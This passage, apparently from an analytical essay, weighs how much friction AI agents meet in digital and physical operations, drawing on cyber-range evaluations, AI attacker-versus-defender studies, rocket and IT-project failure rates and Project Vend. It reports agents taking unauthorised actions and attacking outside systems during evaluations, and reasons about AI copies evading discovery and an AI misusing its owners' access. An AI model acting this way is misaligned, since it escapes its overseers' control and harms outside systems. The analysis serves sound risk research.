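If the sceptics are right, each failure that people notice raises *f* for other AIs as well as for the one that failed. This weakens Ord's point that an AI could survive the loss of some copies, because people who find one copy know to look for the others. If 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery in a given week, there is a 63% chance that someone finds at least one that week.

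The July incidents are an imperfect test, because the agents were trying to complete evaluations, not to seize power. According to Forlini, OpenAI said that in response it had improved its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, introduced faster ways to stop an unsafe evaluation and begun strengthening the isolation of models under test. AISI began to restrict internet access in its cyber ranges and to introduce monitoring that can block an action during a trial. It also worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agent had left there. These changes would probably make a second attempt harder for the same agents.

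The first warning did not prevent the second incident. OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Four days later, agents at the institute began taking unauthorised actions in trials that still had open internet access and no live monitoring. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in both incidents. Four days is little time to change a testing programme, but the institute's job is to find risks of this kind, and it admitted it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. Organisations with less expertise may well take longer to adapt.

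There are also signs of a wider response to AI's cyber abilities. AISI mentions guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and a joint call for action by the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 85% of breached organisations said they planned to spend more on security because of threats from advanced AI models. Neither source attributes these steps to the July incidents. Guidance and spending plans also add friction only when organisations act on them.

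The sceptics' argument is fairly convincing when applied to the organisation that suffered the failure, but less so for others. Their more ambitious hope, that early failures will lead to worldwide limits on dangerous AI, would require much more than better-monitored tests, and it depends on people noticing the failures. After the July incident, AISI began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

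## Whether the friction comes from opponents or from the medium

Monitoring, bank checks and bot checks mostly exist because somebody wants to stop certain operations. This suggests a narrower version of the claim that digital work has little friction, in which friction comes only from people who resist the work and not from the medium. If so, an AI would meet almost no friction when nobody minds what it is doing, but if it worked against other people, it would meet about as much as they could create.

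Researchers can test whether friction comes from opponents or from the medium by running the same operation with and without defenders, keeping the network, the agent and the time limit the same. Any failures that remain without defenders must come from the medium or from the agent, and changing the agent's model helps separate those two.

The effects of these causes can't simply be added, though. In the earlier example of a 20-step operation with three attempts per step, the agent succeeded 99.8% of the time if no failure was fatal and 81% if one failure in five was. Suppose the fatal failures are the ones a defender notices. Removing the defender would raise the success rate by about 19 points, but so would using an agent that never failed at a step, because the defender would have no failures to notice. The loss therefore depends on both the defender and the agent's mistakes. Real defenders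 can also notice successful steps, so they would cause even a flawless agent some trouble.

### Attacks on networks that nobody defends

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3.

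With only ten runs each, a rise from three to six could easily be chance. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which is better evidence of progress because no model had solved it before.

The two versions of Mythos Preview failed in 11 of 20 runs on The Last Ones, although nobody was resisting them. The medium was probably not the main cause, because different models completed very different numbers of steps on the same network. AISI also capped each run at 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the cap. Most of the failures probably happened because the agent made mistakes or ran out of tokens before it could finish.

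Real networks are harder targets than these ranges. In the ranges, the agent starts with access to a small, weakly secured network and faces no penalty for setting off alerts, so hardly any of its failures end the attack.

AISI and the security company SpecterOps have since built a harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls, including software that automatically protects individual machines, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost another run to an unrelated infrastructure problem (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity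 simulation*).

Friction from the medium spoiled one of the 24 runs by the two Astra models. The defences spoiled none of them, although they had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol completely. Precautions that nobody adjusts during an attack can create a lot of friction for one model and very little for its successor.

Several things made the attack easier than it would be on a real network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, which worked poorly on the simulated machines. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Most importantly, no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).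 Comparing Zero Energy with The Last Ones can't show how much difficulty defenders add either, because the two networks differ in many other ways.

### The same networks with defenders added

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, come closer to a proper test. They had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 attack several practice networks, then attack four of them again with AI defenders present. They summarise the result as a fall in attacker success from 41–100% to 0–55%. The table shows what the attacker captured on those four networks, measured in planted targets on the first two and in machines on the other two.

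| Network and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | A smaller model defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one protected | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines, all protected | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, one protected | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 18 to 20 of 30 |
| 30 machines, all protected | 20 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Company network | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Network of two organisations | 16, including some outside the original 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

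Several of these results fall outside the 0–55% range in the summary. The attacker still captured 60–70% of the targets when one machine was protected, and 85% of the machines when the smaller model defended the company network. The 55% figure comes from the attacker capturing 6 machines against Opus 4.6, compared with 11 without a defender. Even in that run, the attacker gained control of the accounts of the whole network.

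The figure of 11 also comes from the better of two undefended sessions. In the other, some workstations crashed and the attacker captured only 6 machines, the same number as against the Opus 4.6 defender. The defender did slow the attack, which took just over 12 hours instead of about 4.

The smaller model noticed the attacker on the company network after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took two hours. But the smaller model then failed to change the passwords the attacker was using, and four hours in, it locked itself out of its own computer. This fits Watts's view that the balance of friction between the two sides matters more than the total, because a defender can lose through its own mistakes.

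On the network of two organisations, the undefended attack took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the two defended runs ended after roughly 7 and 5 hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. In undefended sessions of 4 and 10 hours, the attacker had gained only 3 machines each time. A fairer estimate is therefore that the defenders reduced the attacker's gains from about 3 machines to none.

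The smaller model may not deserve credit even for that. It put its blocking rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attack. The attacker still captured nothing, because strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, already in place before the defender arrived, kept it out during those five hours. These protections had not been enough when the attacker had two days.

On the 30-machine network, the successful defenders stopped the attacker by blocking connections to every server. In a real company, this would also have shut out customers and staff, but the experiment did not measure that disruption. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) does count such disruption. In 134 simulated attacks, the automated defender that best limited damage also had the highest average cost of defence, while human operators were the best at avoiding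 false alerts. A company that has to stay open would probably accept a weaker defence than one that stopped the attacker completely.

Two other features of the experiments favoured the defenders. On the company network and the network of two organisations, the defenders had a 30-minute head start and full documentation, and the attacker was noisy despite instructions to be discreet. In one run it set off more than 4,000 alerts within 32 minutes. There were also only four defended runs on those two networks, so the results suggest that active defenders can create a lot of friction but don't reliably measure how much.

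The study also found friction on another practice network, which nobody defended. There, 8 of 10 runs with Claude Opus 4.5 ended early because the connection dropped or a tool stopped responding. A better-run platform would probably have avoided most of these failures, and an attacker with enough time could have started again. But someone who looked only at those ten runs would conclude that nearly all the friction came from the medium.

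Removing the defenders does not help an agent that cannot do the task. As the attacker, the smaller model captured none of the 164 targets on eight undefended networks. A weak agent like this fails because of its own lack of ability rather than because of opponents or the medium.

### Weak and strong defenders

In *ZERO-APT*, Zheng and Zhu (2026) varied the strength of the defender. The attacker was already inside a Windows network and had to complete one of five tasks, such as stealing login details or reaching a second machine. The weak defender searched for signs of the attack in logs full of ordinary activity. The medium defender had clean logs and four detection rules, and the strong one also had information about the attacker's usual methods. Zheng and Zhu tested their own attacking system and three others, all using Claude Opus 4.7, with 100 runs for each combination.

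| Attacking system | Weak defender | Medium defender | Strong defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Zhu's system | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT, with a person entering its commands | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora, which plans the whole attack in advance | 84% | 20% | 0% |

Every system did worse as the defender got stronger. Every run included a defender, but the weak defender hardly ever made a correct detection against Zheng and Zhu's system, so 94% is probably close to the rate with no defender. Since all four systems used the same model, the differences between them come from how they organise the work. The ability to change the plan mattered most when the defender was strong.

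Aurora's results also show that an obstacle does not have to react to hinder a planner that cannot change course. Against the weak defender, Aurora succeeded in all 80 runs of four tasks. In the fifth task, where the researchers had blocked the most obvious route beforehand, Aurora succeeded in only 4 of 20 runs, compared with 18 of 20 for Zheng and Zhu's system. This 20% success rate matched Aurora's overall rate against the medium defender.

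The strong defenders differed from the medium ones only in what they knew about the attacker, and this knowledge reduced the success rate of Zheng and Zhu's system from 77% to 52%. The result gives some support to the sceptics who expect early failures to make later attacks harder, provided that victims share what they learn.

But the percentages depend heavily on the rules of the simulation. The network had only two machines, and the defender could not disconnect anyone. A third AI judged the defender's evidence in each round and cancelled the attacker's gains if the evidence was convincing. The judge also told the attacker how it had been detected, which a real security team would not do. However, a real team could end the whole operation after one detection. The clean logs also helped the two stronger defenders, because the logs lacked most of the harmless activity that causes false alarms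 in a real network.

Opponents may account for a growing share of the remaining friction as models improve. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on its network attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that required evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the two organisations evidently use different standards for the term.

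### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Long before these experiments, political scientists asked why cyber operations achieve less than people expect. Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that such operations are a form of subversion. The attacker secretly turns somebody else's system against its owner, and so has to work with a system that others designed and can change at any moment.

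Maschmeyer argues that this forces a choice between speed, intensity (the size of the effect) and control over what happens, so attackers who gain in one tend to lose some of the other two. An attacker in a hurry learns less about the system, so the attack is more likely to fail or spread to the wrong places. A larger effect takes longer to prepare and gives the victim more to discover.

His evidence is five operations that Russia or groups linked to it carried out against Ukraine:

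| Operation | Outcome | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, May 2014 | Officials restored the systems in time for the vote | Intensity |
| Power grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, after well over a year of preparation | Speed |
| Power grid, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour, after roughly two and a half years of preparation | Speed and intensity |
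| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destructive software spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia | Control |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | Most of the recorded victims were in Russia | Control |

Maschmeyer's theory does not separate opponents from the medium, but his cases can be sorted that way. The electricity company's own engineers could switch off the same substations in minutes, because they know the system, have the passwords and don't need to hide. The attackers needed long preparation largely because they were acting without the owner's consent. They used some of that time to learn the system, but they had so much to learn only because nobody at the company would explain it to them.

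Intensity also depended partly on opponents. In 2015, Ukrainian staff restored the power by operating equipment manually. The 2016 attack may have fallen short for a different reason. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had probably wanted to cause lasting physical damage, and that one part of their software failed because of a programming mistake.

The loss of control in 2017 happened without an opponent interfering. NotPetya and BadRabbit spread by themselves, and they reached Russian companies because of their design. Their developers may not have minded the damage abroad, in which case this was not friction, since the plan worked as intended.

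Five operations by one side against one country are a narrow basis for a general theory. The cases also differ in their targets and in the attackers' skill, so the trade-off is hard to isolate. A more skilled group might be faster, do more damage and keep better control at once. Maschmeyer's theory can accommodate this because it describes a tendency. Skill improves a group's options, but at any given level of skill, acting faster still tends to mean doing less damage or losing some control. But a defender of the theory could then explain away any fast, powerful and well-controlled operation as the work of an unusually skilled group.

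On this view, the question is whether AI would act like a large increase in skill. The strongest evidence that it would concerns speed. Help Net Security reports a median run on Zero Energy of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, while the attackers of Ukraine's grid needed many months. The comparison is very loose, because Zero Energy was small, had no staff, and required the models only to gain administrative control, whereas the attackers in Ukraine wanted a particular physical effect. But studying an unfamiliar system and building tools for it took much of the time in both cases, and models are clearly getting faster at this.

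AI does less to improve control. Even an attacker with a good model usually has no exact copy of the target to rehearse on, and faster work leaves people less time to catch mistakes. The GTG-1002 attackers had to check Claude's claims for this reason.

### Friction without an opponent

The Morris worm was an early example of a cyber operation that went wrong without any resistance. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He wanted it to spread widely without drawing attention. Within hours, infected machines were running so many copies that they slowed severely or crashed. The worm is usually estimated to have infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, though this figure was little more than a guess.

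The cause was Morris's own error. His program checked whether a computer already had a copy, but he feared that administrators would fake the sign of infection to keep it out. So he had the program sometimes ignore the answer, and he badly underestimated how many extra copies this would produce. When he realised what was happening, he and a friend arranged for an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program, but the worm had clogged the network and the message got through too late to help.

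Applying the removal test to those first hours would show that the operation failed with no defender present. But the faulty rule was in the program only because Morris expected defenders. An opponent can thus cause friction before doing anything, because an attacker's precautions complicate the plan and give it more ways to fail. The FAA and Microsoft outages of November 2026 are simpler cases, since nobody involved was trying to outwit anyone.

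Organisations also slow their own operations. Critics of US Cyber Command blame much of its slowness on how it is organised. The army, navy and other services recruit and train its staff separately, and an operation may need the agreement of several agencies. Before the command attacked Islamic State's online propaganda in 2016, for example, American officials argued over whether to warn the countries where the servers stood, a question that would have arisen however well Islamic State had protected the servers.

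This complicates Maschmeyer's explanation, because an observer who sees only that an operation took two years cannot tell how much of that time the attackers spent studying the target and how much waiting for permission. AI would also speed up such a command less than its performance on cyber ranges suggests, because an AI working for a government has to wait for the same approvals as its human colleagues. An AI that acts without authorisation skips those approvals but also loses any help the government could have given it.

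### Checks that outlast the fraud

Some friction persists after the opponents who caused it have gone. After the Bangladesh Bank theft, the New York Fed agreed on extra authentication for the bank's payments. If all theft stopped tomorrow, the next payment would still have to pass those checks. In a removal test lasting a week, the delay would therefore appear to come from the intermediary bank. But after twenty years without fraud, the two banks might drop the checks to save money, which would show that the delay had depended on thieves.

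Security measures can also fail on their own. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed surgeries. No attack caused the crashes, so this was friction of the medium, but the companies had installed the software only because they feared attacks.

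These cases weaken the claim that friction in the medium comes only from opponents, because people whom nobody is opposing meet it too. They don't quite refute the claim, since opponents could still be the ultimate cause. That is plausible for passport checks and CAPTCHAs, but not for the cut cables in Dallas or the dropped connections in the practice network, which would have caused trouble even if there were no thieves.

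### Permitted and opposed operations

Suppose a company asks an agent to copy its customer records to a new server. The agent has the passwords, can restart the transfer if it fails halfway, and can ask a colleague if it gets stuck. It may still be delayed by occasional outages, the wait for a manager's approval, checks added because of past fraud, and its own errors. Retrying deals with most of the outages. For permitted work like this, the claim that the medium is smooth is roughly right about the machines, but it omits the friction caused by intermediaries and by the agent itself.

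An agent that tries to copy the same records without the company's consent faces the same outages, but a failed transfer may set off an alert, and the agent cannot ask anyone for help. The extra friction depends mainly on whether someone is watching and can act in time. Zero Energy had no such defender, and the Astra models always succeeded there. The best system failed about half the time against the strong defender in *ZERO-APT*. An attacker who can choose among thousands of companies will look for one that resembles Zero Energy, but an attacker who needs one particular company's records has to face that company's defences, whatever they are.

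Many operations fall between these two cases because they involve several parties who may disagree. Perplexity's shopping assistant had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. An AI that misuses access its owners gave it starts with all the advantages of permitted work, including passwords, documentation and helpful colleagues, and keeps them until somebody notices. The friction then rises abruptly, because the people who run its computers can switch it off. At that point the AI is in a weaker position than an outside attacker, who does not run on the victim's machines.

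## Digital and physical operations measured against each other

All the measurements so far cover only digital operations. To show that digital operations meet less friction than physical ones, we need measurements of both. An agent that fails half the time against a strong defender may still do better than a burglar, but nobody can tell without figures for burglars.

A fair comparison would match the digital and physical operations in novelty, size and stakes. Novelty matters because people have already found most of the faults in things they do often. A larger operation has more steps that can fail. If the stakes are high, people prepare more carefully, which lowers the failure rate but makes each attempt slower and more expensive. The comparison would also use the same definition of failure for both operations and, ideally, have the same agent attempt both. None of the comparisons below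 meets all of these conditions.

### First attempts

In both a software release and a rocket's first flight, something that worked in tests meets real conditions. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from a research programme at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Respondents reported what share of their changes or releases degraded the service and needed a repair, such as a rollback. The most common answer was 8–16%, a range that also contains the median, and about 38% of answers were higher.

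New rockets fail much more often than software releases. Of the 40 that first flew between 2010 and March 2025, 18 (45%) failed on that flight, according to Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*. But most software releases change a product that already works, so a modified rocket from an experienced company is a closer match. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) counted 15 failures (10%) in 151 first or second flights of new or modified American rockets from developers with at least five earlier successful launches. That is about the same rate as for software.

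If all launches count, rockets even have the lower failure rate. Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* lists eight failures among that year's 259 orbital launch attempts, or 3%.

| Attempt | Share that fail | Time to repair or try again | Main cost of another attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software release | Most often 8–16% | Less than a day for 57% of respondents | Staff time |
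| First flight of a new rocket | 45% | Usually months or years | A new rocket |
| First or second flight, experienced US developer | 10% | Usually months or years | A new rocket |
| Any orbital launch in 2024 | 3% | Usually weeks or months | A new rocket |

A low failure rate may be a sign of high friction that people have already dealt with in preparation. Launching a rocket therefore doesn't necessarily involve less friction than updating an app just because it fails less often. If a failed app release costs $5,000 to repair, a 12% failure rate adds $600 to the cost of an average release. A 3% chance of losing a rocket worth $70 million, roughly the advertised price of a SpaceX Falcon 9 launch, adds $2.1 million to the cost of an average launch. Rocket companies spend years on tests to keep that chance low, while a software team can reasonably release a change it is less sure of, because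 it can undo the damage the same afternoon.

The time between attempts also affects how fast people learn. Cross and Vesely estimate that a hypothetical new rocket has a 13.4% chance of failing on its first flight and a 1.3% chance after ten flights without a failure. Those ten flights may take years. A team that releases software every working day makes ten releases in two weeks, although about a quarter of DORA's respondents release less than once a month.

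A failed launch can also end a programme. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times between March 2006 and August 2008 before its fourth flight reached orbit, and by then the company was almost out of money. Of the 18 rockets in Slingshot's list that failed on their first flight, four had not flown again by the time of the article, not counting Spectrum, which had crashed only recently. The failure rate falls from 45% on first flights to 27% on second and 6% on third, partly because unsuccessful rockets drop out of the count.

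These samples are small. Seradata's earlier *Analysis and Data* found that 3 of the 10 brand-new rockets since 2000 had failed on their first flight, compared with half of those since 1990, and suggested that new rockets were getting more reliable. The later figure of 45% does not support this.

The definitions of failure differ as well. In its survey, DORA counts a release as a failure if it needs a quick fix, even if few users notice, whereas a failed launch usually destroys everything on board. People also disagree about which launches failed. Isar Aerospace's Spectrum rocket fell into the sea about half a minute after liftoff, but the company's chief executive called the flight "a great success" because it had left the ground. Slingshot counts the first flight of Europe's Ariane 6 as a failure, although the rocket reached orbit and released several satellites before its upper stage failed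 to restart.

Rockets also depend on software. Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996 because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. Engineers could have found this error easily on the ground by running the software with simulated data from the new flight path, but in flight it destroyed the rocket.

### Large projects

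Releases are small operations. The best-known figures for large ones come from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why big projects go over budget. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner compare each project's final cost with its budget when it was approved, after adjusting for inflation. The table shows some of their results.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Share that overran by at least 50% | Average overrun among those |
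|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 186% |
| IT | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% | 206% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

IT projects are less likely than dams or buildings to go badly over budget, but those that do overrun by far more. A $10 million IT project in the worst 18% ends up costing about $55 million on average. The figures imply that the other 82% finished slightly under budget on average, so the worst 18% account for the entire average overrun. An earlier study of 1,471 IT projects, by Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier (2011), shows the same pattern. The average overrun was 27%, but one in six projects overran by an average of 200%.

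Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, the bell curve. Suppose about 2.3% of projects cost more than double their budget. If overruns followed a normal distribution with an average of zero, about 3 projects in 100,000 would cost more than triple their budget. Under a power law, a common kind of fat-tailed distribution, the number of projects above a given overrun falls by a fixed factor each time that overrun doubles. If that factor were 2.8, about 800 in 100,000 would cost more than triple their budget. The average of past projects is then a poor guide, because a single extreme case can change it a lot.

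Large failures in IT projects are evidence against the view that digital work runs smoothly. Five projects might finish on budget, suggesting that there is little friction, before a sixth ruins the company. Levi Strauss, the jeans manufacturer, planned a new computer system with a budget of less than $5 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe how the company then could not fill orders, had to close its American distribution centres for a week and took a charge of $192.5 million.

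One reply is that these failures come from organisations rather than from software. Managers change their minds about what they want, departments disagree, and suppliers promise too much. A dam also has a fairly clear purpose, whereas a payroll system has to reproduce hundreds of rules that nobody has fully written down. If this is right, the overruns reflect friction from intermediaries, and some reflect only an unrealistic original budget, which is a planning flaw rather than friction.

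The reply is partly convincing, because a typical IT project lacks tests like those that guided the port of Bun. But an AI that installs a payroll system must deal with the same departments, so friction from people still slows it down. In a later paper on 5,392 IT projects (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues also propose a technical cause. The parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one part can force changes in many others. They showed in a computer simulation that this could produce a power law, which makes the explanation plausible but does not prove that it caused the real overruns. Levi Strauss's project seems to have involved both causes, since the new system also had to work with Walmart's.

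The percentages also make large physical projects look somewhat better, because a small IT budget can grow fivefold before anyone cancels the project, but few governments could find five times the money for a nuclear power station.

The bottom row doesn't fit a simple contrast between digital and physical work, because solar farms are entirely physical and keep to their budgets better than anything else in the table. Flyvbjerg and Gardner explain this by pointing out that a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so the builders repeat the same small task and get better at it. A nuclear power station is closer to a single huge task. Most large IT projects are like the power station. Software is free to copy, but a company replaces its payroll system perhaps once in fifteen years, so it has little chance to improve through repetition.

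### Laboratory work

In biology, researchers can compare what AI models know about physical work with what people achieve with their help. On the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a set of written questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of the time, including o3, and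 the other 76 to use only the internet.

Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The models had scored highly on written questions, but they did not give people a clear advantage in the laboratory.

However, the trial was too small to rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. So few participants succeeded that the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

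Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. On the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The researchers also combined the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

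The difference between the written test and the laboratory also has several possible causes, and physical friction is only one of them:

- Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.
- The models themselves made mistakes. In one task they often recommended the wrong materials, which is an error by the AI.
- Some skills are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something.

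The study also had no digital task for comparison. To measure how much of the difficulty came from the physical world, researchers would have to give similar beginners an equally unfamiliar software project, again with and without AI. Most of the group without AI might fail at the software project too.

The results show that unlimited retries help little when each one is slow. Participants could repeat a task as often as they liked, but some procedures took several days, and the trial ended after 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks proved much harder than expert consultation and a pilot test had suggested, even though no opponent interfered and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. The exception was cell culture, which far more beginners managed than the researchers expected, although people traditionally learn it from an experienced colleague.

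The models in the trial date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that newer models could do, especially models connected to automated laboratory equipment.

### A real shop and a simulated one

An AI that runs a shop can be tested both in a simulation and with real customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500, emails suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the original paper (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476.

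Anthropic and Andon Labs then had a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (2025), the business was worth about $1,000 at the start and less than $800 about a month later.

Several of the losses involved customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. They talked the agent into discount codes, asked for reductions on prices it had already quoted, and got some goods free. One employee asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and the agent bought a stock of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. This caused the business's largest single drop in value. When someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense if almost every customer was an employee, the agent said it would end the discount, then brought it back within days.

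Other mistakes had little to do with pressure from customers. The agent told people to pay into an account that did not exist. It also ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online.

The shop's customers wanted it to exist, so they were not quite opponents, but they also wanted tungsten at low prices. Vending-Bench uses a formula to set how much customers buy at each price, so its simulated customers can't ask for discounts. The simulation therefore left out the people who caused much of the shop's trouble. Physical work caused little of that trouble because Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

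The comparison can't show how much worse an AI does in a real shop than in a simulated one. The real shop was run only once, the two tests used different models, and the real shop's loss of about a fifth in a month is not far outside the result of the simulation's worst run. But the real shop did reveal a weakness that the simulation could not test.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money. It helped to require the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Customers then faced higher prices and longer waits, so the shop improved partly by adding friction on purpose. That month, The Wall Street Journal ran a similar shop in its newsroom with much the same kind of agent, but the reporters tried to make it fail by misleading it. They persuaded it to give away nearly everything, including a games console,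 and it lost hundreds of dollars.

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder. Vending-Bench 2 includes suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Simulations can include some of this friction once someone has encountered it in a real shop.

### Learning from the physical world

Some writers argue that physical operations will stay harder for AI because nobody can learn to do them from text. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made an early version of this argument in Vox in 2014, in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. According to Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014), Lee's first point was that genuine intelligence requires practical experience as well as raw computing power. He added that machines depend on people to supply their power, repair them and build their replacements.

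The writer Sarah Constantin argues in *Rethinking AI* that "mastery of the physical world must flow through interaction with the physical world". She doubts that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough information for an AI to invent something that works on the first try. For example, she would bet that no drug will reach clinical trials without laboratory experiments on cells or tissue first, however good the software for predicting its effects becomes.

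In these examples the AI lacks knowledge, and it meets friction because getting that knowledge takes experiments, which require time and materials and often go wrong. The AI can send instructions to a commercial laboratory and receive the results as data instead of running the experiments itself, but it still has to wait for the same cells to grow, and the laboratory must also agree to do the work.

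In her post, Constantin also retracts part of her earlier scepticism. She had assumed nobody would spend much on teaching robots with AI, because training in simulations had a poor record and training in the real world was expensive. Investors then put $675 million into one robotics company, Figure AI. She now expects the industry to eventually build minds as intelligent as people's, so her remaining claim about experiments does not depend on AI staying weak.

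Robots have begun to learn from their own attempts. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π*0.6 had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The model had practised on real robots while people stepped in to correct its mistakes. This practice roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

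Practice of this kind is slower than software tests but cheaper than rocket tests. Suppose an attempt takes three minutes, including cleanup, and a technician who costs $40 an hour looks after one robot. Each attempt then costs $2 in labour, and 10,000 attempts cost $20,000 and take 500 hours. If the technician can look after ten robots at once, the same practice costs $2,000 and takes 50 hours. The robots cost extra, but a failed attempt may only spoil a coffee or crumple a shirt. The cost of a failed physical operation can thus range from a few dollars to tens of millions.

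Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that digital work avoids such limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that software spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work, even if everyone can download it on the same day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

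These figures describe adoption, which differs from friction in a single operation, because a company that has not started using AI has not tried and failed. Slow adoption causes friction when an operation depends on such a company, for instance when an agent sends an electronic invoice to a supplier that accepts only paper. The figures are also two years old, and use has grown since then.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI learns more slowly when mistakes do serious harm. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to beat the best chess players within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving the software, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to digital tasks such as booking travel and serving customers, where errors do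 enough harm to make learning from real attempts difficult. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an agent may have to learn it separately in each company. On this view, an agent learns to book travel more slowly than it learns chess, although it can do both entirely through software.
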